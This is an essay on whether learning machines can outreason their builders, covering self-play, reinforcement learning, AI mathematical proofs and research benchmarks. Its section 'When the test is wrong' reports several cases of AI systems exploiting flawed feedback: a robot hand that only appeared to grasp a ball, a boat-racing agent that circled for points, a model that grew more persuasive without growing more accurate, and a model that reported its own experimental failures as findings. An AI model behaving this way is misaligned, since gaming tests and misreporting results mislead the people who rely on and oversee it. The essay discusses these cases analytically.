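Early writers on computers often discussed this question in terms of chess. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) supposes that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program, who could then weaken its play. IBM's Deep Blue showed that a machine could outplay its designers when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which none of them could have done. They had worked out how to score positions, with a grandmaster's help, and the machine applied their method to about 200 million positions a second.

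Deep Blue is a counterexample to C2 if playing better chess counts as reasoning better. But a critic could say that it only applied its designers' reasoning faster than they could. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a stronger reply in 1952, in a paper on whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He discussed Descartes's principle and proposed a machine that varies its play at random and keeps what wins. The designer must supply a source of variation and a way of selecting, but not good chess moves. Ashby later argued that intelligence is largely a matter of selection. Almost anyone can generate possible moves, but choosing the right one is hard, so a machine that chooses better than its designer is more intelligent in that respect.

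In lectures in the late 1940s, John von Neumann, who helped found expected utility theory, approached the problem by considering machines that build other machines. A machine seems to need to be more complicated than anything it builds, because it must contain both a description of the product and the equipment to assemble it, so each generation would be simpler than the last. Von Neumann avoided this decline by using the description in two ways.

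1. A constructor reads a coded description and builds the machine it describes.
2. A copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the copy.

If the description covers only the constructor and copier, the offspring is exactly as complicated as its parent. If it also includes an extra part, the offspring has that part and is more complicated. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some threshold of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complicated ones. He had no exact measure of complexity, though, and a more complicated machine may not reason any better. His construction also leaves open where a better description would come from.

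In 1950 Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing an adult mind directly. An experimenter would look for a good "child machine" by trial and error, teaching one, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. Turing compared the machine's structure to inherited material, the changes to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

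He also expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the pupil. Teachers of children are in the same position, and some of their pupils surpass them. But Turing had not shown that his way round C2 worked. He admitted that his own experiments had taught a child machine only a few things, by methods too unorthodox to count as a real success.

### Finding an unknown string

Trial and error can produce an answer that the searcher doesn't have at the start. Suppose, for example, that a program has to find an unknown string of 20 bits, and a tester reports how many bits of each attempt are correct. The program starts with a string that has ten bits wrong. It flips a random bit, keeps the change if the score rises, and undoes it if the score falls.

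| Bits still wrong | Chance that a flip helps | Average trials until one does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 |
| 5 | 25% | 4 |
| 2 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

The average number of trials is the sum over all ten stages:

20/10 + 20/9 + 20/8 + … + 20/1 ≈ 59

Guessing whole strings blindly takes far longer. There are 2²⁰ strings, or 1,048,576, so a program that never repeats a guess needs about 524,000 trials on average. The gap grows quickly as the string gets longer. With 40 bits, half of them wrong at the start, flipping takes about 144 trials and blind guessing about 550 billion.

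The program that flips bits uses no theory about the string and wastes many trials on bits that were already right. A better reasoner would try each position once and finish in at most 20 trials. The search can therefore succeed without good reasoning, though good reasoning lets it finish in fewer trials.

All of this advantage comes from the partial scores. If the tester reports only "all right" or "not yet", a string with 19 correct bits gets the same response as one with none. Each failure rules out only one string, so the program can do no better than blind guessing.

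The tester in this example already knows the answer, so the example may seem rigged, but many tests don't require that knowledge. A stopwatch can show which of two sledges is faster even if nobody knows how to design the fastest one. C2 doesn't account for the possibility that a builder who can't produce a good design might still be able to set up a test that favours better ones.

### Programs that learned to play

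Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote one of the first programs to improve in this way. His draughts (checkers) program scored a position by a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces each side had. It then looked several moves ahead and used the scores of the positions it might reach to score the current position again. If the two scores differed, it adjusted the weights to bring the first closer to the second. In 1959 Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in eight to ten hours of play, to beat the person who wrote its program.

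Arthur Samuel didn't think his checkers program had refuted Lovelace. In 1960 he wrote that a machine can't do anything until someone has instructed it how to proceed. That was true of his program, because he had written its learning procedure, but the procedure found weights he hadn't known, and they made the program a better player than he was.

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from each backgammon position. It learned mainly from the difference between successive estimates. If V is its estimate now and V′ its estimate after the next move, the basic rule is

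new V = V + α × (V′ − V)

where α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the network estimates a 60% chance of winning, but after the next move it estimates 50%. If α is 0.1, it lowers the estimate for the earlier position to 59%. At the end of the game the actual result replaces V′, and over many games this information spreads back to earlier positions. TD-Gammon also came to prefer some opening moves that experts had rejected, and many experts later adopted them.

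Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, started from random play and the rules of Go. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search then used the network to examine many possible continuations and usually found better moves than the network had suggested. Training adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had found and to predict the winner, which made the next search better. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

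| Program | Games against itself | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | 1.5 million | Lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion |
| AlphaGo Zero after three days | 4.9 million | Won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days (larger network) | 29 million | Won 89–11 against a later version, AlphaGo Master |
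| AlphaZero at chess | 44 million | Won 155, lost 6 and drew 839 against the program Stockfish |

A Go program's only feedback is whether it won, which is similar to the tester's report of "all right" or "not yet". A beginner who played only champions would lose every game and learn little from the results. But a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. One side wins each game, so the results show which moves work better even when both sides play badly.

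DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate human experts. This network predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. The builders' knowledge of Go helped at first, but it did not limit what a machine could learn without it.

Self-play leaves gaps because a program trains only on positions that arise in its own games. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays above human level. The opponent learned to build a trap that KataGo failed to recognise, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, later used the same trap to win 14 of 15 games. KataGo was a far better player overall than its designers, but it still made a mistake that a beginner could learn to avoid.

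### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew on 70 years of AI research to argue that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which helped for a while and then held back progress. In his view, general methods that could use more computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually did much better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He wrote that he wanted AI agents that "can discover like we can."

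If Sutton is right, a builder's understanding of a task doesn't limit how well a machine can do it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that successful systems still contain a great deal of human ingenuity. For example, people designed the networks that apply the same detectors across a whole image. His point is fair, but it concerns how to build a good learner. It doesn't support C2, because a designer can know how images are organised without knowing how to recognise every object in them.

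Language models at first learned mainly by imitating human text, which might seem to limit them to human reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, tested what trial and error could add. DeepSeek started with a model trained on text and gave it problems in mathematics and programming. The model wrote several answers to each, and an automatic checker rewarded correct results and the required format. Nobody showed it examples of good reasoning during this stage. Training then made the better answers more likely, using the score

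(reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer scores about 1.73, and each of the others about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. It can therefore improve only on problems it sometimes solves. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

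On problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, the model's success rate rose from 15.6% to over 70%. It began to write longer answers, check its steps and go back when something looked wrong. Its answers were often hard to read, and some mixed English with Chinese, because the rewards hadn't discouraged this.

Some later experiments suggest that such training mostly makes a model's best reasoning more frequent. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than the originals with one attempt per problem, but that the originals often solved at least as many problems when each model had many attempts. This weakens the claim that the models learned entirely new methods from reward. Still, a reasoner has improved greatly if it does reliably what it previously did once in a hundred attempts. People's performance on Wason's cards also depends more on what they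 usually do than on what they could work out.

### Proofs nobody had found

Mathematics suits this kind of training because a computer can check a formal proof. In autumn 2026 AI systems produced proofs that had eluded mathematicians for decades, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns a puzzle about colouring the points of a network, where the colour at one end of each link determines the colour required at the other. The conjecture is that even when some colouring satisfies nearly all the links, finding one that satisfies more than a tiny fraction of them can be NP-hard.

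OpenAI released the proof on 6 October, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a computer can't originate anything, unless "originate" means more than producing an idea that no person had had.

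In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) reports that Alpöge announced the result in a four-page note and said that the method also covers the generalised hypothesis. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the formal proof consisted of more than 175,000 modules that passed Lean's checks, including those of two independent verifiers. Since Alpöge is an expert who worked with the model, this proof shows what a person and a machine can do together, so OpenAI's proof is the more direct counterexample to C2.

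Like the tester that reports only "not yet", Lean doesn't grade a proof by how close it is to being right. But mathematicians and machines can divide a proof into smaller results and check each separately. The 20-bit string shows how much this helps. If the tester gives a yes or no for each block of five bits, each block has only 32 possible versions and takes 16.5 guesses on average to find. Finding all four blocks then takes an average of 66 guesses instead of 524,000. The blocks are given in this example, though, while a mathematician has to find a useful way of dividing the problem.

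Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that open questions will remain hard for computers for essentially the same reason they are hard for people. No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. They also think that recent successes relied on brute-force search, which can settle only logically simple statements, such as that an object with a certain property exists. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, covers infinitely many cases, so checking them one by one could not prove it.

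The theorem about algorithms remains true, but it covers all possible statements and doesn't show which ones are out of reach. Dean and Naibo were also right to distinguish finding a proof, which involves a search with no fixed limit, from checking one, which doesn't. This difference allows people to train a machine to find proofs they can't find themselves.

### Choosing what to try

Trial and error takes a lot of time and resources when each trial is a real experiment. In the search for the string, choosing trials carefully reduced the number of trials from 59 to 20. Scientists call the corresponding skill research taste. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and measures the parts that concern experiments.

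The test has eight open-ended problems from AI research. A model decides which experiments to run, a separate coding program carries them out, and the model uses the results to decide what to do next. Every model uses the same coding program, so none can score well merely because it writes better code. At least two experts attempted each problem, 24 in all, and the best attempt set the standard.

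Claude Opus 5.5 did best among 20 models. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard, so it could match in about 10 hours of computing a result that took an expert 23. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on only eight problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did.

The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The improvement in their final scores has not sped up in this way. A small rise in the final score can correspond to a large reduction in computing, so how fast progress appears depends on the measure. People chose the problems the models worked on.

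Other tests suggest that AI models find it harder to choose a problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes *SnyderBench*, a test in which the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which models had to discover a new training technique. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the gain from a technique that people had devised, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. That is a demanding standard, because the test compared the models with a single successful human invention.

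Laboratory biology gives similar results. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records available to real laboratories at 20 decision points and asked what to do next. The two best met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The criteria were based on what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative. Even so, the hints helped the agents much as rewriting a medical problem in whole numbers helps people solve it.

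### When the test is wrong

These examples refute C2 as a general principle, but a weaker version still holds. Although a learner can surpass its builders' reasoning, it can't be expected to surpass the test that selects its behaviour. If the tester for the 20-bit string has one bit recorded wrongly, the search will still take about 59 trials and will end with that bit wrong, which further searching won't correct.

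Human ratings can contain errors of this kind. Suppose trainers had asked the students who judged Linda to rate a model's answers, and each answer earned one point for every student who approved of it. The wrong answer would have averaged about 0.85 points per student and the right one 0.15. Training would have moved the model towards the wrong answer until it gave that answer almost every time, so it would have made the error more consistently than the students did. Hiring more raters would not help, because most of them would make the same mistake.

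Training a system on human judgments can reward it for only appearing to succeed. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's choices between short videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a language model on human approval could make it better at convincing people without making it more accurate. Evaluators who had a few minutes for each answer accepted wrong answers more often after the training.

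Automatic scoring can also reward the wrong behavior. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge R1-Zero's reasoning because the model might have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

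Builders can often run a test instead of relying on poor judgement. Most of the students who bet on Tversky and Kahneman's die preferred the longer sequence, which can never be the better bet. Any of them could have learned this from a program that rolled a virtual die 20 times, counted the wins for each sequence and repeated this thousands of times. The shorter sequence comes up in about 12.5% of trials and the longer one in about 8%. Someone with the wrong intuition could write that program, and a learner trained on its results would make the right choice.

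Trial and error works when checking a solution is easier than inventing one. A Go program can finish millions of games in a few days, but a policy for reducing poverty may take ten years to show results, and people may still disagree about whether it worked. If each of the 59 trials in the string example took a year, the search would take longer than most people's careers. Simulation can shorten the wait, but only if it is accurate enough.

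Research is hard to check in this way because experts disagree about its quality. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with one another only about 77% of the time, even after they had discussed their differences and the study's designers had kept only confident judgements. A model can learn from ratings like these, but they are much less reliable than a proof checker.

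The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 none of six models, including the two that score highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a particular obstacle to learning by trial and error, since a model has to recognise better work in order to select it.

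In the previous round, the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an important mistake from that round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human researcher could make the same mistake, but Epoch would expect a colleague to catch it.

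The results don't show that AI fails at everything Epoch does. Epoch had removed a task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one in one attempt, and that work is now partly automated. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the test useful, but the remaining tasks will tend to be ones models fail.

Even a perfect checker may test the wrong thing. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI could solve major problems but objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), their declaration, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because people could rarely do it without finding ideas that others could learn from and use elsewhere.

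The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came two months later, illustrates their concern. It first appeared in a formal language that made it unreadable to people, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). It was 17.4 million lines long. Anthropic then used Claude to reduce it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*. That is still 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page, and a shorter proof may not be easier to understand.

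Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding change. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is thousands of pages long, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs as they do long human ones. This may well happen, but knowing that a statement is true would still be different from understanding why.

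AGI would have to do more than produce correct proofs, because human mathematicians also explain them and decide which questions are worth asking. Trial and error can teach a machine to explain only if someone can test explanations. One possible test is to give students an explanation and see whether they can then solve new, related problems. This would be slower and less certain than checking a proof in Lean, but nobody would have to know the best explanation in advance.
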